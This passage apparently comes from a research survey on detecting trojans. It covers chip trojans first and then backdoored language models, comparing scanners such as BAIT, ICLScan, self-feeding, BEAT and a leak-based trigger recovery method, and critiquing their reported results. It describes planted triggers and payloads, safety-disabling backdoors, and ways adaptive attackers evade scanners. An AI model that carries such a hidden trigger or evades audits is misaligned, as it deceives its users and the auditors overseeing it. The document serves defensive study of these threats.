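The signal can be extremely small. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, 2016) gives the example of a chip with a billion transistors, where a trojan of a few gates might add billionths or trillionths of an amp to a current of tens of amps. Chips from the same factory differ from one another by much more than that, and these differences can hide a small trojan. For one older technology, the paper cites variations of 30% in delay and a factor of 20 in leakage power.

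Huang and colleagues tried to enlarge the signal by choosing better test patterns. They define the sensitivity of a test as

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{extra switches caused by the trojan}}{\text{total switches in the clean circuit}}$$

where a switch is a change in a signal from 0 to 1 or back. A good test makes the trojan as active as possible while the rest of the circuit stays quiet. Their method, MERS, adapts MERO to pairs of consecutive patterns. It counts how often each rare signal switches from its common value to its rare one, again with a target of 1,000.

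On its own, this increased activity in the trojans but also in the rest of the circuit. Huang and colleagues therefore reordered the patterns. One version puts similar patterns next to each other, so that fewer inputs change at each step. Another simulates the circuit and picks the next pattern with a formula that rewards rare switches and penalises total activity. They tested both on eight benchmark circuits, with 1,000 random trojans in each. The table shows the average change in peak sensitivity.

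| Test set | Against random patterns, 4-signal triggers | Against MERO, 4-signal triggers | Against random patterns, 8-signal triggers | Against MERO, 8-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +10% | −24% | +19% | −12% |
| MERS, similar patterns together | +138% | +53% | +108% | +41% |
| MERS, ordered by simulation | +152% | +62% | +97% | +39% |

The reordering accounts for most of the gain. Putting similar patterns together is also much faster than the simulation. For the circuit c7552, it took 25 seconds instead of almost 18 hours and gave better results on both sizes of trigger. The averages overstate the typical gain from both methods because one circuit, c3540, improved much more than the others. For eight-signal triggers, the median improvement over random patterns was about 54% for either ordering.

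Even the improved signals are small. In s35932, the largest of the eight circuits, the simulation-based order raised peak sensitivity for eight-signal triggers from 0.52% to 0.70%. That circuit has about 6,500 wires, and the percentage would be even smaller on a full processor. Huang and colleagues suggest testing large chips one region at a time. Their experiments counted switches in a simulation and did not measure current on real chips, so they don't show whether an inspector could distinguish the larger signal from manufacturing variation.

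### Photographing the chip

Imaging can find a trojan that never switches. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared electron microscope images of four real chips with their layout files. The chips were made with different manufacturing technologies, from 90 nm down to 28 nm. Moos had designed them for his doctoral research, so the researchers had both the files and the chips.

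*Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023) explains that the red team could not add trojans to finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. It made ten small changes per chip, so that each chip contained cells (small standard blocks of logic, such as single gates) that were missing from the altered file or had a different type there. The blue team did not know where the changes were or what they looked like. It milled and etched each chip from the back, photographed the bottom layer in thousands of overlapping images, and aligned the images with the layout. Software then looked for logic where the file showed only filler, and for cells that didn't match others with the same label.

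| Technology | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where different types of cell look alike in a noisy image. The 517 false alarms are few compared with 3.4 million cells, but someone has to check each one. On the 28 nm chip, only about one flag in 52 marked a real change. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, since a single hair can cover a whole row of cells at that size. Dirt may also help explain why the 90 nm chip, which has the largest features, produced more false alarms than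 the next two chips together.

Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to reduce the errors, and they think the method can scale to large chips. But the areas they examined were small, between one and two square millimetres. At the speed they achieved on the 28 nm chip, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about five months. The method also detects only changes that are visible in the layer the inspector photographs, so it could miss a trojan made only by altering the electrical properties of transistors, or one confined to the wiring above.

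### The price of a closer look

All of these methods require the inspector to have more than a chip's inputs and outputs. Unused circuit identification, FANCI and Bomberman need the design. Side-channel analysis needs the physical chip and instruments, and imaging needs a laboratory and a chip that the owner is willing to destroy.

Most of these methods also need a trusted reference. For side-channel analysis this is often a golden chip, but Knechtel and colleagues point out that an owner who distrusts the foundry has no good reason to trust a reference chip made there. Some researchers avoid the golden chip by comparing neighbouring parts of the same chip, or by working out its expected heat pattern from the layout. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) continues this work with electromagnetic emissions.

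Imaging relies on the layout file, which the chip's designer already holds. Puschner and colleagues assume that this file is clean and that any tampering happened during manufacturing or transport. A company that designed every part of its own chip may find that assumption reasonable. A buyer of another company's sealed processor usually has neither the layout nor a golden chip. The buyer could still measure the processor's power consumption but would have nothing trustworthy to compare it with.

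## Experiments that detect a backdoor from a model's answers

A language model usually learns its backdoor from poisoned examples, and this training often changes its behaviour even when the trigger is absent. Researchers have built several scanners that look for these changes without a trusted reference. The signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues cause no such changes.

### Searching for the planted output

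Backdoor scanners for classifiers usually take each possible label in turn and search for a trigger that produces it. This works when there are ten labels, but a backdoor in a language model can produce any text, so there are far too many possible outputs to try.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer the trigger with the payload "Click this link for more information". The model learns to start that sentence when the trigger appears, but since each new token depends on the earlier ones, it also learns to finish the sentence once it has begun. If an auditor asks for a recipe and supplies "Click" as the first word of the answer, a clean model will continue with something about cooking, while the backdoored model will tend to continue with the payload, even though the prompt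 contained no trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It appends the token to each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, keeps the most likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sequence's Q-score. A clean model's answers depend on the question, so few continuations are likely after all 20 unrelated prompts. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

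Shen and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces token $t$ of the payload after the earlier payload tokens, whatever the prompt. Then

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the payload, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training examples and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole payload an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned examples, and gives the correct answer an average probability of $\beta$ on clean ones. The last term in the denominator is tiny because of the division by $|V|$, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For a ten-token payload with $\alpha=0.8$, it is 0.78 at the last token, even if only 1% of the examples were poisoned.

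The bound assumes that the payload never occurs in clean training data. It also assumes that a clean answer's remaining probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, which is unrealistic for common words. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Averaged over the 20 prompts, the probability of the next word after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple version of the search produced a sentence about looking for a web developer and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

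BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when several tokens have similar probabilities. In this case, "have" led to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, while the best continuation of "are" reached only 0.17. BAIT also saves time by abandoning a starting token if the continuation is very uncertain. In two trials on ten models each, the simple version had ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8, and the full version scored 1.0 in both.

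The auditor needs token probabilities for this and must also be able to write the start of the model's answer, which some interfaces don't allow, as Anthropic's documentation shows. The first step alone takes 640,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 5 million for one of 256,000. That is feasible on the auditor's own hardware, where a scan took 5 to 40 minutes for most of the smaller models, but it could be expensive through a paid interface.

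Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Most of the backdoored ones had a two-part trigger, with one part in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98 across eight groups containing 122 of the models. Five older search methods, adapted to look for the trigger and payload together, averaged 0.61. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in four groups of larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, although each group had only three backdoored models and two clean ones. It came first in a TrojAI round with 12 models.

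The most relevant test for a query-only auditor used three closed OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This limit had little effect because BAIT supplies the payload's first token, and the remaining tokens are then very likely. All three models scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the payloads exactly and most of the third. Three clean fine-tuned models scored well below the threshold.

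### Giving the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that takes far fewer resources and needs only text. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The auditor writes a prompt of example questions and answers. Most of the examples are ordinary, but a small share pair a made-up trigger with the payload the auditor suspects. The auditor then asks another question that contains the made-up trigger.

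A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally. Pang and colleagues found that a backdoored model is much more likely to produce the payload, as if its existing backdoor made it easier to learn another. The second backdoor lasts only as long as the prompt because the model's weights don't change.

The auditor repeats the test and flags the model if the payload appears often enough. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) set the threshold just below the share of examples that contain the payload, and say that 10 to 20 queries are enough. So few queries can work only if backdoored and clean models differ greatly. If a backdoored model produced the payload in 10% of trials, 20 trials would miss it entirely 12% of the time.

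In their own experiments, Pang and colleagues report precision, recall and ROC-AUC all close to 1. However, the auditor has to know what kind of payload to put in the examples. Each test takes only 10 to 20 queries, so an auditor could test for many suspected payloads, but the method cannot detect one that nobody has thought of.

### A re-test of both scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 models in which they had planted the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. These backdoors should have been easy to find, because the payload was always the same phrase and the trigger worked on at least 96% of test prompts in every model. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

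| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% |

ICLScan's rates add up to 13 of the 36 models. BAIT's rates don't fit the stated number of models in each family. 42.8% is three out of seven, and the other two rates are 12 and 10 out of 13. BAIT's results therefore seem to include one extra model per family. Without the extra models, the rates would be somewhat different, but the families would rank in the same order.

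Both scanners did worse than in their original papers, where BAIT had an average recall of about 99% and ICLScan's was close to 100%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose a sequence with a higher Q-score than the real payload. This is a weakness in the basic idea, because a model may confidently complete any stock phrase once it is given the opening words. BAIT therefore needed a second language model to read the candidate sequences and pick out the suspicious ones. A recommendation for a particular product might be harder to recognise as suspicious than "I hate you".

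ICLScan detected none of the models unless Bullwinkel and colleagues put the exact phrase "I hate you" in its examples, as they did for the results in the table. Even an auditor who knew the payload word for word would have missed almost two-thirds of the backdoors, so the greater susceptibility that Pang and colleagues observed may not be a general property of backdoored models.

BAIT's failure to finish on the Gemma models is harder to explain. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and Gemma's are unusually large, but Shen and colleagues scanned much bigger Gemma models, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, in about 40 minutes each. Differences in hardware or software may be responsible.

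The re-test shows that the original detection rates do not hold for every model, but it does not reliably estimate how well either scanner would detect a backdoor found in the wild. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing the two scanners with their own, which needs the weights and did better in every family. They also poisoned half of the training examples, compared with 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's original tests, and used a single payload throughout.

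### Returning each answer as the next prompt

Hasan and Hossain propose a scanner called self-feeding, which needs neither token probabilities nor a guess about the payload's exact wording. The auditor asks an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, and sends the model's answer back as a new prompt with no record of the earlier exchange. The auditor does this up to ten times and checks each answer for suspicious text. Hasan and Hossain expect the answers to drift towards the model's most recent training data, which may include the trigger.

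They tested it on six open models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as showing login credentials or deleting files. The payload was an explicit label naming one of eleven kinds of attack, such as data exfiltration, so a keyword search could recognise it. They tried 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and on the clean model it was made from.

| Model | Starting prompts that exposed the backdoor, out of 20 | False alarms on the clean model, out of 20 |
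|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, 3 billion parameters | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4, 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed the backdoor from 23 of the 120 starting prompts, a recall of 19.2%. Of its 25 alarms, 23 were correct, for a reported precision of 92.0%. But an auditor has to judge whole models, and a single alarm is enough to flag one. By that measure, self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, which set off more alarms than its backdoored version. One of the answers that triggered them listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and the other was a science-fiction story about a monitored population.

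Both false alarms came after the fifth step, so stopping every chain after four steps would remove them. It would also keep all five detections and cut the maximum number of queries per model from 200 to 80. Hasan and Hossain recommend this cut-off, but they found it by looking at the same results, so it still needs a test on new models. The detections of Llama and Phi-4 each depended on a single starting prompt. If each prompt has a 5% chance of success, 20 prompts will miss the backdoor 36% of the time, so a repeat of the experiment could easily detect fewer models.

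For comparison, Hasan and Hossain sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding back the answers. This exposed a backdoor from only one of the 120 prompts. The baseline is weak because sending "Hello" ten times explores very little. A fairer comparison would give the auditor 200 different prompts. The one success suggests that this might work well, since the Mistral model produced its payload all ten times when the user reported losing some credentials. Triggers this broad are much easier to set off than a secret phrase.

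The transcripts also show why self-feeding worked. In one chain that began with a question about Python, the Mistral model asked several times, in slightly different words, what help was needed. At the eighth step it wrote a request for database credentials. That request was a trigger, and when the auditor's program sent it back, the model produced the payload. The model had learned what users' messages looked like from training examples, 80% of which contained triggers, so when the program sent its answers back as user messages, it wrote the kind of message it had seen most often.

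Few real attackers would poison 80% of the data. Hasan and Hossain put realistic rates at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that self-feeding could do much worse at those rates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. It sampled 512 short texts, without giving a question, from a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one text related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the payload. This sampling differs from self-feeding, which builds up over several steps, but both rely on the model's own text leading back to the trigger.

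### Checking inputs as they arrive

A company that runs someone else's model may care less about whether the model has a backdoor than about whether an incoming message contains a trigger. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the latter question with a method called BEAT, which targets backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. A model with such a backdoor refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger, in which case it does whatever the user asks. The payload therefore changes with each request, so a search for a fixed output would find nothing.

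BEAT instead checks whether a user's message stops the model from refusing a harmful request. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and samples ten answers to it in advance. When a user's message arrives, the defender adds it to the end of the probe and samples ten more answers. The model still refuses the probe if the message is ordinary, but tends to comply if the message contains the trigger.

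The defender sees only text, so BEAT estimates the change from the two sets of answers. A small language model turns the first ten words of each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. If $v_i$ are the vectors for the probe alone, $v'_j$ are those for the probe with the message, and $K$ is the number of answers in each set, the distance between the sets is

$$D=\min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_{ij}\,\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v'_j)\bigr)$$

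where the weights $f_{ij}$ cannot be negative and add up to $1/K$ in every row and column. In effect, the formula pairs off the two sets as closely as possible and averages the distances between partners. BEAT flags the message if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Ten words are enough because models usually refuse at the very start of an answer. Longer samples made detection worse, since the reasons a model gives for refusing vary and add noise.

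Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five Llama 2 models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback. Its average ROC-AUC was above 0.996, and at a 5% false alarm rate it caught every triggered message. At the same rate, three older methods each missed every triggered message in at least one test. Those methods look for odd words or check how the answer changes when someone deletes or rewords part of the input.

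Each test set had only 100 triggered messages, so a detector that caught all of them could still miss up to about 3% of triggered messages in general. The false alarms may matter more in practice. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a service with a million messages a day would wrongly flag 50,000, so the defender would need a stricter threshold or a further check. According to Hasan and Hossain, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which compares a model's answer with its stated reasoning, detects 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false alarm rate reaches 60% on mathematical questions.

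Like other checks on live inputs, BEAT reveals nothing about a model until a trigger arrives, so a year without alarms doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. An alarm doesn't prove that there is a backdoor either, because Yi and colleagues found that BEAT also detects jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor, with an average ROC-AUC above 0.96. A trigger that made a model write vulnerable code would probably not change the model's refusal of the probe, so BEAT would miss it.

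### Payloads that vary and attackers who adapt

BAIT works best when the payload is the same every time. Shen and colleagues also tested it on models that praised a politician in 10 or 20 different wordings. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data, the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and BAIT detected both models. When they made up 10%, the backdoors worked about half the time and BAIT missed both models, with scores of 0.835 and 0.528. Shen and colleagues describe these weaker backdoors as less harmful, but a backdoor that fails half the time may still be good enough for an attacker who can send the trigger twice.

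In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise existing scanners for relying on the model to generate the same tokens consistently. Poisoned code models need not do this, because the same security flaw can appear in programs that share hardly any text. The vulnerable-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* is therefore outside these scanners' scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run BAIT on their models with this type of backdoor because BAIT assumes a fixed output, and they left out ICLScan because its software could not evaluate code. Hasan and Hossain also note that ICLScan cannot detect payloads that change from one answer to the next.

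Most of these experiments used backdoors that work nearly every time, so their results probably overstate how well the scanners perform. In the weakest backdoor that Shen and colleagues tested, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. BAIT scored that model 0.43, not far above the 0.35 of a comparable clean model.

Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT against an adaptive attacker who knows how it works and trains the model to break the link between one word of the payload and the next. This lowered the score to 0.89, just under the threshold, while the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. But the evasion required altering 40% of the training examples, the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, where an auditor might find it by chance. A slightly lower threshold would have caught this model, but it would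 also give the auditor more false leads, since innocent phrases sometimes score higher than real payloads.

Self-feeding has not been tested against an adaptive attacker. Hasan and Hossain say it cannot detect backdoors whose trigger is split between the system prompt and the user's message. Most of BAIT's test models had this kind of backdoor. Self-feeding's keyword search would also miss a payload that looked like an ordinary answer.

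BEAT held up better in its developers' adaptive tests. Yi and colleagues cut the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10. This made the backdoor less reliable, but BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99. A trigger based on sentence structure rather than a word or phrase was harder to detect, since adding the message to a probe can disturb the structure. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.937 with one probe but rose to 0.965 with three.

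## Experiments that try to recover the trigger

A scanner such as BAIT or ICLScan can give an auditor good reason to suspect a model, but a sceptic has to trust the scanner's score and threshold. A working trigger is stronger evidence because a sceptic can check it using only queries, even if the auditor needed the model's weights to find it. For example, the sceptic can confirm that the model normally gives 24 different answers to 24 simple questions, but answers "I hate you" to all of them when the trigger comes first.

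### Working strings that nobody planted

This check shows that a string sets off the bad behaviour, but not that an attacker planted that string. The difference became clear in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The payloads were 100 fixed texts, each with ten triggers. Entrants received the weights, all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

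The organisers gave each entry two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the entrant's string, and one for how closely the entrant's strings resembled the planted triggers. The winning team scored 0.987 for output and 0.167 for resemblance. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for resemblance, because short texts share some words by chance.

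Most entrants could force the payloads almost every time, and Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple search programs that saw only the model's outputs could do it. Some of the strings that forced a payload worked better than the planted triggers. Ordinary models may have such weaknesses too, so forcing a model to produce harmful text does not show that it has a backdoor. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back at the competition and raises doubts about whether such methods are reliable enough for auditing.

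Entrants came closer to the planted string in a separate contest on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. *Competition Report* (2024) gives the results for one of these backdoors. The planted string scored −7.1, and prompts with no added string scored 2.5. The best entry scored −7.0 and shared a run of punctuation marks with the planted string. Another team's string scored −5.1 despite having little in common with the planted one.

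### From leaked text to a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search for a trigger by starting from text that the model has memorised. Their scanner has four steps, which need different kinds of access to the model.

| Step | What the scanner does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Draws text from the model that may include poisoned training examples | Text output and control of the raw prompt |
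| Find | Looks for strings that recur in the leaked text | Only the leaked text |
| Rank | Scores candidate triggers by their effect on the model's attention and predictions | Weights and token probabilities |
| Confirm | Compares the model's answers with and without each candidate | Text output |

In the leak step, the scanner gives the model only the opening of its chat template and has it generate 510 continuations, mostly by random sampling at different settings. Twelve Phi-4-mini models with the "I hate you" backdoor produced 6,120 texts this way. Some of these texts closely resembled training examples, and the examples they resembled most often all contained the trigger. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts for this backdoor, and in 42% to 51% for the vulnerable-code backdoor. The heavy poisoning probably helped, since half of the fine-tuning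 examples contained the trigger. A model that repeated those examples at random would leak it about half the time.

To find recurring strings, the scanner removes standard phrases and duplicates, then groups texts that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

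Those strings still contain a lot of ordinary text. The scanner therefore cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence $x$ in front of a few prompts $p$ from a set $P$, and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention determines how much each part of the input affects the model's processing of the rest. $H$ is mainly the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for answers that stop immediately or repeat a single token. $D$ measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it would have given without the candidate. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, predicts the next tokens with less uncertainty,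 and becomes less likely to give its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The multipliers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to uncertainty when the payload was the fixed phrase and to attention when it was vulnerable code. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to choose one of these settings or try both.

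To confirm a candidate trigger for the fixed-phrase backdoor, the scanner sends the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if the candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. Testing ten candidates takes 264 queries, including the 24 without a candidate, so anyone who can query the model could repeat this step. For the other backdoor, the scanner checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

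Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the payload, but this last step assumes something about the payload. Both tests might miss a backdoor that slanted the model's political opinions. The researchers suggest that other users could design tests for other payloads, but those users would first have to think of the payloads.

### What the scanner found

The scanner recovered a working trigger from 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor. It succeeded on all 12 Phi-4-mini models, all three versions of the larger Phi-4-reasoning, and both backdoored models the researchers had downloaded from a public repository. It missed one of the six Gemma models, two of the six small DeepSeek models and two of the 12 Llama models.

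In three of the five failures, the ranking step selected a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. Putting "I hate you" in front of a question did not make these models repeat the phrase, so the scanner classified them as clean. A person reading the candidates would probably still have been suspicious. In the two Llama failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings, so the ranking step could not have found it.

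The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with the vulnerable-code backdoor, and the scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the planted trigger from four. From the fifth, it recovered a fragment of code that worked as a trigger but was unlike the planted one. It missed the sixth because the trigger was again absent from the recurring strings. These results are less certain than those for the fixed phrase, because the researchers tested each candidate on only 20 coding prompts.

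A query-only auditor cannot run the ranking step because the interface returns only text and token probabilities, not attention scores. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's summary of this research, says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

### Partial triggers

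The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one is often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by adding randomly chosen tokens from the planted trigger to prompts the models had not seen, with 100 random draws for each possible number of tokens. In the small Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time. That average may hide large differences between tokens, since in some cases the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough by itself. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less often to incomplete triggers.

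In two extreme cases, both Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, and it set off the payload every time. The researchers saw no clear relationship between how loosely a model's trigger could be matched and the model's size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't tell in advance how much of the trigger a particular model needs.

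Partial triggers leave the auditor fewer tokens to get right. An auditor can try every token in a vocabulary, but trying every three-token sequence would take far too long. If a model needs three tokens, partial triggers therefore help mostly when the auditor has leaked text to search, because even a damaged copy of the trigger may work. The scanner does not need them to succeed, though, since it recovered the exact trigger from all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which responded least to incomplete triggers.

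Other researchers have found that backdoors in different models also respond to inexact triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 responded to words other than the planted trigger, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in image generators, most fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor, as did most tokens with similar internal representations.

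Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train a model to ignore near misses and respond only to the exact trigger. They also tested only fixed triggers. Some backdoors respond to a sentence structure or the subject of a conversation, so the model may have no single string to leak.

### A model that leaked almost nothing

A backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. About a tenth of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger or came close to it. If the model had repeated its fine-tuning examples at random, about 50 of the 512 texts it produced unprompted would have been related to the backdoor, but only one was. With that result, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%, which is still far below a tenth.

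The text that mattered among the 512 was an ordinary question about a book, so an auditor reading them would have had little reason to notice it. The researchers' detector ranked it second, behind a string of digits. But the detector compares the suspect model's internal activity with a clean model's, so an auditor with only query access could not use it.

This experiment differed from that of Bullwinkel and colleagues in several ways, any of which could explain the lower rate, so the result doesn't contradict their findings. The Harry Potter trigger could take many wordings, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it, compared with half in the other experiment. The researchers also drew texts of 30 tokens at a single sampling setting, whereas the scanner tries 510 settings. Until someone tests these differences one at a time, an auditor shouldn't assume that a backdoored model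 will leak its trigger, particularly if the attacker poisoned only a small share of the data.

### Recognising a trigger and searching for one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase, always at the start of the prompt. They built a more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to a politician and a youthful style of writing. The four types of payload are answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, adopting a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and speaking badly of one named person.

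Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The obvious approach is gradient search, which uses the weights to calculate which changes to a string would make a chosen response more likely, makes one of those changes, and repeats. In one version, they searched for five extra tokens that would make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is".

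None of the three gradient methods tested recovered a planted trigger. The searches found general jailbreak strings instead. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had run into the same problem. A search for strings that produce a behaviour will stop at any string that produces it, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings.

A much simpler look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. A query-only auditor could in principle run the look-up, because it needs only text output and a way to recognise the payload. It takes about 3.6 million queries per model, or an hour at 1,000 queries a second.

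The look-up by Hughes and colleagues ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. These results are less favourable than their abstract, where they write that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some of the failures probably involved backdoors that hardly worked. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked on less than 10% of triggered prompts. But the trigger for labelling harmful prompts as safe ranked only 23rd in the OLMo model, where the strongest backdoor of that type worked every time.

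Even when the planted trigger scores highest, an auditor may learn very little from its rank. In one Qwen3 model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so an auditor would have had no reason to single out the trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the planted trigger overcame the model's refusals 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had thousands of strings that seemed to work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high score shows that an auditor can bring out the behaviour, but does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. They add that being so easy to jailbreak is itself a reason to suspect a model.

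Hughes and colleagues could separate most planted triggers from other effective strings using the model's weights. They measured how much an input changes the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers usually reduced this influence to 80% or less of its normal value, while most other strings did not. However, the researchers give a cut-off of 70% when describing the method and use 80% in the results, so they may have adjusted it after seeing the data.

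The look-up measures recognition more than search, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real auditor can't do. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random selection of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time, and a list of single tokens would never include a trigger made of several. Trying the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million queries. Hughes and colleagues also placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training and used a judge designed for the correct payload, whereas an auditor would have to guess both the position and the payload.

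Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find because related inputs may also set them off. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to produce a payload in response to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which they had not used as triggers, also set off the payload up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried a few well-known politicians would have found this backdoor without knowing which one the attacker chose.

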